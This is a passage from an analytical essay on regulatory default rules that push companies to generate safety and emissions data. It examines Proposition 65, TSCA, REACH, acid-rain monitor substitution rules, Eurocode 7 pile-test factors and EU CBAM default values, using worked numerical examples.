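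She has since widened the argument. Her 2004 article, according to the abstract reproduced in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, argues that firms also spend money on discrediting public research when the stakes are high. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) argues that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that liability depends on. A company that can do this has an alternative to testing that the simple formula leaves out.

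Her 1997 remedy is close to a penalty default. If a manufacturer hadn't done minimal testing, which at first might mean one or two short laboratory studies, courts would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness. The plaintiff would still have to show exposure to the product and a serious harm that the product might have caused. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with later tests or other evidence. A manufacturer that had tested its product comprehensively and found it safe would be immune from suit. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

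The presumption would make *S* at least as large as the cost of the lawsuits that a company could avoid by testing. But it would mainly produce cheap tests, because the burden of proof would return to the plaintiff once the company had done the minimum testing, even if the results were worrying. Wagner accepts that liability would then give the company little reason to investigate further, and expects market pressure to prompt any follow-up studies.

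### When several companies make the same chemical

A safety study can benefit companies that didn't pay for it. (Polinsky and Shavell set this problem aside by assuming that every firm makes a different product.) Suppose four companies of equal size make the chemical in the first example, with *a* at 0.5. A smaller margin would save each of them $5 million, and a bad result would cost each of them $2.5 million. If one company pays for the study alone, its average gain is

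$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 2.5 - 3 = -2$$

| Who pays (average gain, $m) | Company that runs the study | Each of the others | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All four equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Each company would like another to run the study, and none will do it alone, although together they would gain $1 million. They can solve this by sharing the cost. Wagner notes that the Toxic Substances Control Act had a system for reimbursing companies when other manufacturers relied on their required tests, and that chemical firms pooled money to test a limited number of high-priority chemicals. Under her proposal, companies could pool their money or buy a study, but could not simply cite someone else's.

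Sharing the cost of a study is harder when companies disagree about the likely result. A company that expects an unfavorable result will refuse to contribute, and might prefer to pay its competitors not to run the study. A legal duty to contribute prevents it from refusing once another company has run the study, but one company still has to go first, and the companies may argue over what the study was worth.

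Another remedy is data exclusivity, under which the regulator lets only the company that paid for a study use it, usually for a set number of years. In the example, exclusivity would have to be worth more than $11.7 million to that company, over twice its own saving of $5 million, so the company would need to win substantial business from its rivals. The regulator would also keep applying the margin to the other three companies that make the chemical, despite knowing that it is too large. Those companies may then repeat the study to get their own copy of the result, which wastes money and animals. Compulsory sharing at a fair price seems better for safety data, provided that someone can settle the price quickly.

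### Profiting from delay

The formula treats testing as a single decision, but a company can also wait. Suppose the $20 million saving comes as $4 million a year for five years. If the default applies from the start, every year without an accepted study costs the company $4 million, so it has a reason to hurry. But if the regulator takes two years to review the study, only $12 million of the saving remains and the study loses $1.4 million on average, the same result as cutting *a* from 0.5 to 0.3.

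If the company can keep selling under an old, looser limit until the regulator has reviewed its evidence, it may run a study just to gain time. A $1 million study that the regulator is certain to reject would still be worth running if it delayed the default for two years, because the company would earn $8 million in the meantime. A regulator that allows this would receive many studies, but they would be slow and poor.

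If a company faces no restriction until somebody shows harm, it gains by delaying studies that could show it. Managers may have a stronger incentive to delay than owners, because they can collect the short-term gains and change jobs before a slow-acting hazard comes to light. Wagner cites earlier research on corporate behaviour for this pattern.

### Ordering the test instead

A regulator could order a company to run a specific study by a set date and report whatever it finds. The company complies if the penalty for refusing is larger than its expected loss from testing. In the example with *a* at 0.3, a penalty above $1.4 million would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. An order works even if a favourable result would save the company nothing, though the penalty would then have to exceed $5 million. An order is also better than a default margin at getting unfavourable results reported.

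Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make firms disclose the results, since a duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. But regulators don't know what each test would cost or which hazards most need study. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A company facing a default margin, by contrast, can compare its own costs with its expected savings and choose the study most likely to settle the question.

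Legislatures have also made testing orders hard to issue. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act as Wagner described it in 1997, EPA could require testing of a chemical only if existing data were insufficient and it found either a possible unreasonable risk or potentially substantial exposure. The agency therefore often needed some information about a chemical before it could demand more. By 1989 it had received complete test data for only six chemicals. Companies would probably escape attention if they never tested, but they risked an order for more tests if they volunteered worrying results.

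Requiring tests before sale avoids much of this, because a company cannot sell the product until it has done them. The 1984 review found no toxicity data for 25% of drugs and drug ingredients and 38% of pesticides and their ingredients, categories in which the law generally required testing before sale. For largely unregulated chemicals in commerce, the figure was 76% to 82%, depending on production volume. The comparison favours compulsory testing, though drug and pesticide makers also have to study how their products affect living things to show that they work. The remaining gaps suggest that a legal requirement does not guarantee the data.

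A regulator can use an order and a default margin together. An order suits basic tests that nearly every chemical needs, and chemicals whose makers have reason to fear the results. A default margin suits more specialised studies, such as comparisons of blood levels in rats and people, which are worth their cost for only some chemicals. With both tools, the regulator doesn't have to exaggerate a margin to get data. Even if consumers already ate less of the additive than the default limit allows, she could order the study and leave the factor at 100.

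## Results where firms bear the burden of proof

California and the European Union have both passed laws that hold companies responsible for missing evidence about chemicals. For forty years, US federal law mostly left that responsibility to the government. People who call such a law a success may mean that companies produced more data, that the data were reliable, or that people were exposed to less of the chemical. A law can achieve any one of these without the others. For instance, a company might submit many weak studies, or remove a chemical from its product without studying it.

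### How Proposition 65 works

Proposition 65, which nearly two-thirds of California's voters approved in 1986, requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list has more than 950 entries, according to *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020). Many entries are based on the findings of other expert bodies, and "known" can mean that a chemical has caused disease only in animals.

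Starting a year after the state lists a chemical, any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing anyone to it. Businesses that fail to warn face a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens can sue on the public's behalf, and those who win keep a quarter of the penalty and can recover their legal fees.

A company doesn't have to warn if it can show that the exposure is small enough. For a carcinogen, it must show that a lifetime of exposure at that level would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. In a 2001 case that Karkkainen describes, the plaintiffs sued dentists for not telling patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings harmed anyone, but the court still required the dentists to prove that the risk was insignificant.

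For a chemical that causes reproductive harm, the company must show that even 1,000 times the exposure would have no observable effect:

$$\text{level that needs no warning} = \frac{\text{dose with no observable effect}}{1{,}000}$$

If the additive in the opening example were on California's list for reproductive harm, with the same harmless dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, the company would have to warn above 0.01, a tenth of the usual limit. The statute sets this threshold by dividing the harmless dose by 1,000. A new study could free the company from the duty to warn by showing that a higher dose is harmless, but the margin would stay at 1,000 even if data showed that people are no more sensitive than rats.

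Under Proposition 65, a company that can't prove its product safe enough can keep selling it with a warning, which makes the law much milder than a food-additive limit. If the warning reduces sales only slightly, the company has little reason to test the chemical or remove it.

### Why companies wanted official limits

A company that wants to avoid warning has to calculate the risk, then defend the calculation against anyone who sues. This is easier if California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) has published a "safe-harbour level" for the chemical, because a company whose product stays below that level does not have to warn. Companies may still prove safety in some other way, according to Bloomberg Government's *CA's Proposition 65 Safe-Harbor Level Adds Clarity for Businesses*.

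The dispute over lead shows how much companies value these levels. Lead's safe-harbour level is 0.5 micrograms a day, which was at least ten times stricter than various federal standards. In 2015 an environmental group sued to make OEHHA withdraw it, and lost. According to *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65*, by CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, companies might otherwise have had to warn about any trace of lead or spend hundreds of thousands of dollars establishing their own level. An official level also spares each company from paying for work that its rivals could use.

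Roe (2002), in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy*, reports that California set 282 of these levels in less than five years. The federal programme for hazardous air pollutants produced seven standards in the 20 years before Congress changed it in 1990. For 140 carcinogens, California used a quick method that companies would probably have challenged in court if a federal agency had tried it. By 2002 no company had challenged any of the 282 levels.

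Roe was the law's principal author, so he had a stake in its success, but his explanation is persuasive. When a federal agency fails to set a standard, companies carry on as before, whereas in California they remain open to lawsuits until there is a numerical standard they can meet. Political enthusiasm is an unlikely explanation, because the governor for most of this period had campaigned against the law. His first list contained only 29 chemicals, although the statute called for about 200, and the courts made him extend it.

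It is less clear that the law produced new data. Karkkainen argues that it encouraged companies to generate whatever information the state needed, but Roe says that most of the science behind the levels came "directly from EPA file cabinets". Companies seem mainly to have accepted limits based on existing studies rather than paid for new ones, though that is still useful. The reliance on existing studies also makes California's work look cheaper than it was. The state spent about $5 million a year on the effort while EPA spent about $81 million on chemical risk assessment, but some of EPA's spending had presumably paid for the research that California used.

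The early pace of setting levels didn't last. Karkkainen counted nearly 300 levels in 2006, and Polsky and Schwarzman counted "more than 300" in 2020, when most chemicals on the list still had none. Diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics, joined the list in June 2012. Private enforcers have since served more than 1,400 notices over cosmetics that contain it, according to Bloomberg Government. Yet ArentFox Schiff's *Prop 65 Roundup* (2026) shows that OEHHA was still revising its proposed level for skin exposure in mid-2026. Companies may badly want a level, but an agency needs staff and evidence to set one. DeMuro (2025) reports in *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65* that the director hopes to increase the agency's capacity to set levels.

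### Whether exposure fell

The best-known claim for Proposition 65 is that it reduced air pollution. Large industrial plants must report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Roe used these reports to compare California with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1997, air emissions of chemicals on California's list fell by about 85% in California and about 50% elsewhere. If California's emissions had also fallen by only 50%, its plants would have been releasing more than three times as much by 1997. The 261 chemicals include some that cause reproductive harm, although Karkkainen describes the decline as a fall in carcinogens.

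To check whether Californian companies were cutting all their pollution faster, Roe looked at chemicals that companies had to report to the federal database but that were not on California's list. Emissions of these fell at almost the same rate in California as elsewhere. That is good evidence against a general Californian effect, but it doesn't rule out the effect of other state rules aimed at the dangerous chemicals on the list. Roe mentions one from the same period, the Air Toxics Hot Spots Act.

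Federal rules also changed during those years. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examines five of the costliest air-toxics rules that EPA issued between 1995 and 2000. It estimates that printing plants and pulp and paper mills made important reductions before the rules took effect, while oil refineries, drug makers and wood-furniture makers made little or no extra reduction. Because these rules applied nationwide, they would explain California's larger fall only if the state had more of the affected plants or responded differently. Companies everywhere may also have cut emissions out of shame at appearing in the federal database, so the 50% fall outside California doesn't show what would have happened without any disclosure law.

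The figures have other limits. Companies reported their own emissions, though Roe argues that a change in accounting would have produced a sudden drop instead of the steady decline he found. According to the notes in Environmental Defense Fund's *Air Emissions of Specific Toxic Chemicals*, the comparison adds all the chemicals together and shows each year's total as a percentage of the 1988 figure. A large cut in one common solvent could therefore hide slow progress on a more dangerous chemical. Polsky and Schwarzman call the comparison "proof positive" that the law deterred emissions, which seems too strong. They also say they know of no similar later analysis.

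The evidence is more direct for particular products and places. Lawsuits and settlements led companies to reduce lead in brass taps, hair dye and calcium supplements. After a 2011 settlement over diesel exhaust, port operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach had to electrify equipment and install exhaust filters. These cases make it hard to argue that the law had no effect on exposure, but they don't show how much exposure fell across the population.

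#### What blood and urine tests found

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for a wider effect, using 1999 to 2016 data from a national health survey that measures chemicals in people's blood and urine. For the 11 chemicals with samples from before and after a listing, it tested whether levels changed more among Californians than among other Americans, after adjusting for age, sex, income and ethnicity.

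Levels of six of the 11 chemicals fell significantly after listing, both in California and elsewhere. Levels of three rose, and two showed no significant change. The change in California did not differ significantly from the change in the rest of the country for any of the 11. Across the study's wider set of 37 chemicals, levels generally fell nationwide whether or not California had listed them.

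Proposition 65 may still have worked. Companies that reformulate for California tend to change their products everywhere, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*. If so, people in other states benefit too, and comparing them with Californians will miss much of the effect. But the same results would appear if federal rules or bad publicity had caused the decline in exposure. The study is decent evidence that exposure to several listed chemicals fell, but much weaker evidence that the law caused the decline.

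It also found signs that companies had replaced one suspect chemical with another. California first listed bisphenol A, used in some plastics, in 2013. Between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, the median level in Americans fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S, a close relative that was not on the list, rose by 20%. Because the two chemicals started from different levels, we can't tell from these percentages whether total exposure to them fell. But the figures suggest that part of the drop in bisphenol A came from a switch to bisphenol S, which the law gave nobody a reason to prove safe.

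Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals* reports that nearly 80% of companies in a recent survey had reformulated products to avoid a warning. This supports the claim that the law changes what companies sell. But a company can often reformulate without learning anything about the old chemical or the new one. Polsky and Schwarzman accept that the law alone does little about unsafe substitutes, although some settlements now restrict which substitutes companies may use.

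### Warnings, settlements and free speech

The most familiar complaint is that the warnings are everywhere but give people very little information. A driver who sees a sign in a car park saying that the building contains carcinogens doesn't learn how large the risk is or what to do about it. Polsky and Schwarzman reply that the warnings were meant mainly to make businesses redesign their products, and that only a small fraction of products carry one. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* partly supports them, finding that environmental disclosure rules largely fail to achieve their goals but that those which work through legal liability show the most promise. So the threat of a lawsuit may well matter more than whether shoppers read the label.

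Relying on lawsuits also creates problems. Where OEHHA has not set a level, rival experts argue over the risk in court, or the parties settle. Companies usually know that settling will be cheaper than proving their case, even when their product is safe. In Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026), lawyers describe recent settlements with seafood companies. Two smaller businesses accepted lower penalties and less onerous terms than a larger one, and one of them agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees. A company's size has no bearing on how much cadmium is safe to eat, though the difference in terms may be fair to a small importer.

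Business groups object to the burden of proof itself. CalChamber argues in *Proposition 65* (2025) that the law abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" and attracts bounty hunters. The comparison with criminal law is weak, since a company that loses only has to warn its customers and pay a civil penalty. The complaint about bounty hunters is more serious. Polsky, who used to litigate these cases for the state, and Schwarzman accept that money often seems to be the main motive in suits over trivial risks. The California Legislature's *AB 2577* (2026), a pending bill, would require courts to find that a private settlement benefits the public before approving it.

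Nobody knows what the law has cost. Polsky and Schwarzman quote a handbook's unsourced estimate of perhaps $1 billion in compliance costs across 47,000 businesses, or about $21,000 each. Enforcement has grown. The same handbook counted about 22,000 notices of intent to sue in the law's first three decades, or fewer than 800 a year on average. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 in roughly the first half of 2026.

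The law also faces challenges based on the constitutional right to free speech. Acrylamide forms when people fry or bake starchy food, and it causes cancer in laboratory animals. According to the National Law Review, a federal court permanently barred the state from enforcing its requirement that companies warn about acrylamide in food, because scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer in people. California's attorney general filed a notice of appeal in June 2025. A year later, he agreed to judgment in favour of a cosmetics trade group that had made a similar argument about diethanolamine.

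These cases could undermine the incentive that made Proposition 65 unusual. A company loses under the statute if the science is too uncertain to show that its product is safe, but it wins under the acrylamide ruling if the science is too uncertain to show that the chemical is dangerous to people. It then has little reason to pay for research that might settle the question, and some reason to prolong the disagreement. The state may be right to worry about a chemical that causes cancer in animals, and a company may be right that a blunt warning misleads customers. A warning that described the animal evidence accurately might satisfy both, though it would probably put less pressure on the company.

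### American law when nobody had the data

Proposition 65 puts the burden on companies only after a chemical is listed. Before that, a company that tests its chemical may produce the evidence that gets it listed. The law therefore does little about chemicals that nobody has studied, of which there were a great many.

Roe describes three attempts to count the chemicals that lacked public results for a basic set of health tests. Each looked at the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or sold in the US in quantities above a million pounds a year. In 1997 his own organisation, the Environmental Defense Fund, estimated from a sample that 71% lacked these results. EPA and the chemical industry's trade association then checked all the chemicals and found that 93% and 94% did. Some companies may have had unpublished tests, but the public had no way of knowing what they showed.

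The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to make manufacturers responsible for producing such data. But as Wagner pointed out, EPA often needed some data on a chemical before it could demand more. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

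New chemicals were not much better documented. A company had to notify EPA before making one, but it did not have to run a standard set of safety tests. The same audit found that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. EPA often had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity by comparing its structure with that of chemicals it knew more about. If the agency took no action within the review period, usually 90 days, the company could start production.

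Under these rules, a company gained nothing by volunteering a study unless it expected EPA to object without one. The low counts show that the law produced few data, but not how many of the untested chemicals were harmful or how much people were exposed to them.

### Europe's rule: no data, no market

The European Union took the opposite approach in its main chemicals law, REACH, which came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical each year must register it and submit information on its properties, with more information required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that doesn't register can't legally sell the chemical in the EU. The law covers chemicals already on the market as well as new ones, though companies had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register the existing ones, depending mainly on quantity.

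This default is much harsher than California's because a company can't escape it by adding a warning label. It also applies before anyone has shown that the chemical is dangerous, so a company can't avoid the duty by staying ignorant. Companies that make the same chemical must share data from animal tests and split the cost, so they are less tempted to wait for a rival to pay.

REACH clearly succeeded in getting regulators more data. By the last deadline, in May 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system. Many of the files relied on older studies or on results from similar chemicals, so the number of registrations is not a count of new tests. But for thousands of chemicals, regulators gained information that companies had previously kept to themselves or never collected in one place.

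When the agency checked a selection of files in 2018, it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of them. The share among all files may have been lower, because the agency tends to choose files it already suspects. Even so, many companies could register and sell a chemical without meeting the law's requirements.

This is partly because companies have a much stronger incentive to file something by the deadline than to file good studies. Before issuing a registration number, the agency checks that a file is complete, but not whether each study is adequate. A company that submits nothing loses its market, but one that submits a poor study can usually keep selling. If the agency later finds a problem, it asks for better data and gives the company time to provide them, which can take years for a long animal study.

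The EU responded by requiring the agency to check at least 20% of files in each quantity band instead of 5%. More checks should help, but they would help more if a company risked losing its registration soon after failing one. Suppose a proper study costs €1 million and a weak substitute costs €100,000. If one file in five is checked, and a company that fails only has to pay for the proper study later, filing the weak one costs €300,000 on average. The proper study would be cheaper only if the company expected failing a check to bring an additional penalty of more than €3.5 million.

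Registration doesn't lower exposure by itself. The EU has separate powers to restrict a chemical or to require companies to get permission for particular uses. Registration data can help regulators decide where to use those powers, and may lead some companies to handle a chemical more carefully. A well-documented chemical can still remain on sale in large quantities, and a company may withdraw a poorly documented one only because registering it isn't worth the cost.

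### The 2016 reform and the position since

Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, missing data on a new chemical have counted against the company, at least on paper. EPA must reach a decision on every new chemical before a company can start production. If it lacks enough information to judge the risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has enough. EPA can also order tests that it needs for its reviews without first finding that a chemical may be risky or widely used.

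For most chemicals already on the market, EPA still bears the burden of proof. It has to choose which ones to evaluate and show that they present an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them, and companies can keep selling them in the meantime. More than 42,000 chemicals are in active commerce in the US, according to Knox and colleagues. Polsky and Schwarzman wrote in 2020 that the reform had not yet produced meaningful protection. That was only four years after it passed, but the long dispute over formaldehyde suggests that settling a chemical's risks can take years even after decades of research.

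The US and EU systems were both still changing in 2025 and 2026. EPA's September 2025 proposal on how assessors should weigh evidence could change what evidence is enough to restrict a chemical. The European Commission had planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025, but missed that date. European regulators already have a file for most chemicals in significant use, so their main problem is getting companies to improve the poor files. EPA still has to get companies to produce basic data for many older chemicals.

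## Margins that shrink in steps as data improve

A company that pays for a toxicology study usually learns how far the study will lower the margin only after the regulator has read it. A regulator can remove much of that doubt with a graded schedule that sets in advance how far the margin will fall for each amount of data. The company still doesn't know what its data will show, but it knows that good data will count. Toxicologists have no such schedule, though power-station regulators and foundation engineers do, and the European Union has a related one for the carbon in imported goods.

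### Missing readings at power stations

The US Acid Rain Program makes power stations hold one tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Monitors measure the gas every hour, but they sometimes break down. If a plant could record zero for the missing hours, it would save money by switching its monitor off. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, a section of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the plant to fill each gap with a substitute figure. The lower the monitor's availability (roughly the share of the plant's operating hours with a valid reading), the higher the figure.

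| Monitor availability | Figure for a short gap | Figure for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours just before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to just under 95% | Average of the hours just before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to just under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
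| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

For longer gaps in the first two rows, the plant uses the higher of the percentile and the before-and-after average. The maximum potential concentration is roughly the highest sulphur dioxide concentration that the plant's fuel could produce.

Suppose a plant with no pollution controls runs for 8,000 hours a year. Its gas normally contains 400 parts per million of sulphur dioxide, which comes to 2 tons an hour. The 90th percentile of its recent readings is 500, the 95th is 550 and the highest is 700, while the maximum potential concentration is 1,600. An allowance costs $200. These figures are invented. If every gap is a long one and the true level never changes, a year of missing readings costs the plant the following:

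| Availability all year | Hours missing | Level the plant must report | Extra allowances | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 320 | 500 | 160 | $32,000 |
| 91% | 720 | 550 | 540 | $108,000 |
| 81% | 1,520 | 700 | 2,280 | $456,000 |
| 79% | 1,680 | 1,600 | 10,080 | $2,016,000 |

The plant's manager can calculate the savings before deciding whether to buy a backup monitor. Going from 79% to 81% saves about $1.6 million a year, while going from 91% to 96% saves only $76,000, so the schedule gives plants with the worst monitors the strongest incentive to improve. The incentive also depends on the price of allowances. At $2 each, going from 79% to 81% would save less than $16,000.

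These sums show the incentive but not how plants respond to it. Average availability might be very high because plants maintain their monitors to avoid fines, so a better test would be whether availability fell when allowances became cheap.

The schedule is lenient about short gaps if the monitor has a good record. That seems fair, since every monitor needs maintenance, but a plant could exploit it. If the plant switched off its monitor for 20 hours while it burned dirtier coal, and the true level rose to 900, it would report 400 and hide 50 tons. The schedule alone wouldn't catch this cheating. It prevents it only below 80%, where the plant has to report a level that its real emissions should never exceed.

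A plant with pollution controls can also use partial evidence to lower the figure it reports. Suppose a plant has a scrubber, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide, and its monitor's availability has fallen below 80%. If the plant can show that the scrubber was working properly during a gap in the data, it doesn't have to report the maximum potential concentration. This evidence can't replace the missing measurement, but it rules out the worst case. The plant can then report the greater of the highest concentration expected with the scrubber running and 1.25 times the highest recent reading with it running. If those figures were 160 and 75 parts per million, the plant would report 160 instead of the maximum potential concentration of 1,600.

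### Load tests on foundation piles

Piles are long columns that builders sink into the ground to carry a structure. Engineers can measure a pile's strength by loading it until it fails, but the next pile may stand in softer ground. Under Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundation design, they divide the measured strength by a "correlation factor", which gets smaller as they test more piles. *Ansatz von Streuungsfaktoren bei statischen und dynamischen Pfahlprobebelastungen* (2015), a German engineering article, says this factor allows for variation in the ground and for errors in carrying out and interpreting a small number of tests.

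The engineer divides the average strength by one factor and the lowest strength by another, then uses the smaller answer. Structville's *Design of Pile Foundation Using Pile Load Test (Eurocode 7)* (2018) works through an example with three piles, which carried 4,156, 4,318 and 4,888 kilonewtons before they failed, defined as sinking by a tenth of the pile's diameter. The strongest pile carried 18% more than the weakest, so a builder who had tested only the strongest would have overestimated the others.

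The values usually quoted for the standard's recommended factors are 1.40 for one test and 1.00 for five or more. Countries can choose their own, as the Danish Authority of Social Services and Housing's *DS EN 1997-1 DK NA 2021* (2021) shows for Denmark. Suppose a builder tests one pile and it carries 4,000 kilonewtons. The engineer also divides by a separate safety factor, say 1.1, which applies however many piles the builder tests:

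$$\text{design strength with one test} = \frac{4{,}000}{1.40 \times 1.1} \approx 2{,}600$$

If the builder tests five piles, with an average of 4,000 and a lowest result of 3,600, the lowest result decides the answer:

$$\text{design strength with five tests} = \frac{3{,}600}{1.00 \times 1.1} \approx 3{,}270$$

A building that weighs 60,000 kilonewtons would need 24 piles after one test and 19 after five. If each pile costs €10,000 and each test €15,000, the four extra tests cost €60,000 and save only €50,000, so the builder stops at one. For a building twice as heavy, the same four tests would save ten piles, worth €100,000, and the builder would run them. The schedule therefore leaves small projects with a large margin and gives large projects a reason to test. This seems about right, because on a small job it is sensible to use extra concrete instead of testing further.

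More tests can also lower the design strength. If the weakest of the five piles had carried only 2,700 kilonewtons, the design strength would have been about 2,450 kilonewtons, lower than after one test. The builder still has a good reason to want to know this, because if the building sinks, the builder may have to pay for it and everybody will be able to see what went wrong.

Moormann describes new sets of factors for piles in the second generation of Eurocode 7. Slides from the University of Stuttgart show that the old correlation factors have been split into correlation factors and model factors. Toxicologists split their factors of ten in a similar way. The change should help builders see which part of the margin more tests can reduce and which part comes from the calculation method.

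### Carbon charges on imports

The EU makes its own steelmakers and other heavy industries pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has also charged importers for the emissions from making certain goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, so that production doesn't move abroad. An importer can calculate what it owes using an emissions figure from the foreign plant, checked by an independent verifier, or a default value that the European Commission has published for that product and country.

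Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* explains that the CBAM defaults start from each country's average emissions for a product, or from the average of the ten highest-emitting exporters if there are no reliable data for that country. The Commission then adds a mark-up. For most goods it is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*. S&P Global's *EU CBAM committee approves revised default, benchmark carbon intensity values* (2025) also gives a starting mark-up of 10%, rising to 30% in 2028.

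These steps depend on the year rather than the amount of data. The mark-up on the default rises every year, and a verified figure from the plant removes all of it at once. According to the National Law Review, an importer with partial data can still use real figures for some of a product's input materials and defaults for the rest.

The Commission explains the mark-up in the preamble to the regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). It added the mark-up because some plants emit more than their country's average. It did not think it could check the quality of data from individual foreign plants, so it based the mark-up on how far plants inside the EU differ from the EU average. It phased the mark-up in to give companies time to adapt and because there might be too few verifiers at first. Importers who say they don't know where a material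 came from must use the default for the country with the highest emissions, so that they don't benefit from claiming ignorance.

A 10% mark-up can raise the bill by much more than 10%. EU producers still get some free allowances, so importers get a matching deduction, which shrinks over time. Suppose the average plant in a country emits 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the deduction starts from a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, and a certificate for one tonne costs €80. In 2026 the deduction is 97.5% of the benchmark, so without a mark-up the importer would pay

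$$(2.0 - 0.975 \times 1.4) \times 80 \approx €51$$

per tonne of steel. With the mark-up, the 2.0 becomes 2.2 and the bill rises to €67, nearly a third more. By 2028 the deduction is 90% of the benchmark, and the mark-up raises the bill from €59 to €107. So an importer that buys from an average plant can save €16 a tonne in 2026 by getting a verified figure and €48 in 2028, before paying for the verification.

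For fertiliser the mark-up is only 1%, and on the same figures the saving would be €1.60. S&P Global reported that, according to a commissioner, the aim was to avoid price increases. Fertilizers Europe (2025), which represents EU producers, complained that the low mark-up would "significantly weaken the mechanism". Its members compete with these imports, but its point about the incentive is sound. Early in 2026 importers were using the defaults because real figures for the plants were not available, according to the Irish Farmers Journal article *Brussels suspends tariffs on some fertilisers to offset CBAM costs* (2026).

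A published schedule is useful only if its numbers are right. In July 2026 the Commission had to correct its own tables because staff had made copying errors while compiling them in a hurry, as Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) records. For some products from Albania, Zambia and several other countries, staff had left out the country's own default, so importers faced a general one that was as high or higher. The corrections apply retroactively, which is fair to importers who would have paid too much, but a company that had already set its prices for the year couldn't change them.

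#### How many importers report real figures

Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, more than two years before they had to pay anything. The European Commission's *The application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) reports that real figures covered only 8 to 11% of imports in the first three quarters. The share rose to 46% in the third quarter of 2024 and 53% by the second quarter of 2025. For shipments of more than 1,000 tonnes, it rose from 25–31% to 90–93%. The Commission adds that 95% of importers bringing in more than 50 tonnes a year reported real figures in the third quarter of 2025.

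A footnote in the Commission's report suggests a simpler explanation for the jump than the outreach the Commission credits. Importers could freely use defaults only in the first three quarters. After that, they had to supply real figures or show that they had tried and failed to get them. The jump came exactly when this rule changed, so it is decent evidence that requiring importers to produce data works. It is almost no evidence about the effect of mark-ups, because importers faced neither a mark-up nor a charge.

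The figures were also unverified. By late 2025, only 78 foreign plant operators had registered on the portal where a plant can upload its data once for all its customers. Mondaq reports that importers may now choose freely between real and default values, so the rule that seems to have produced the jump no longer applies.

The first evidence about the mark-up will come when importers declare their 2026 emissions, which they must do by 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, an international partnership on emissions trading. Even then, importers may use the default because they can't find a verifier. EURANIMI, an association of metal importers, says that verifiers can't start checking 2026 emissions until January 2027, must do a full on-site audit for first-time checks, and are too few to finish in time (SteelOrbis, *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension*, 2026). The European Commission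 (2026) published new guidance for verifiers only in August 2026.

The association estimates that an importer might pay up to €100 a tonne with verified figures and €600 to €800 with defaults. At €80 a certificate, even €600 would cover 7.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal, so the higher range probably describes the worst-affected products. The association's members also want a later deadline, but the complaint about verifiers deserves attention because the Commission had the same concern when it wrote the regulation. A cleaner plant that can't get an audit can't respond to the incentive, however large the mark-up.

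#### Dirty plants keep the default

When companies can choose a default, it attracts those whose real figures are worse, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose a country has four steel plants of equal size that emit 1.2, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The average is 2.0, so the default is 2.2 in 2026, 2.4 in 2027 and 2.6 in 2028. The table shows how much verified data would save per tonne of steel at €80 a certificate, before verification costs.

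| Plant's real emissions | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | €80 | €96 | €112 |
| 1.7 | €40 | €56 | €72 |
| 2.1 | €8 | €24 | €40 |
| 3.0 | −€64 | −€48 | −€32 |

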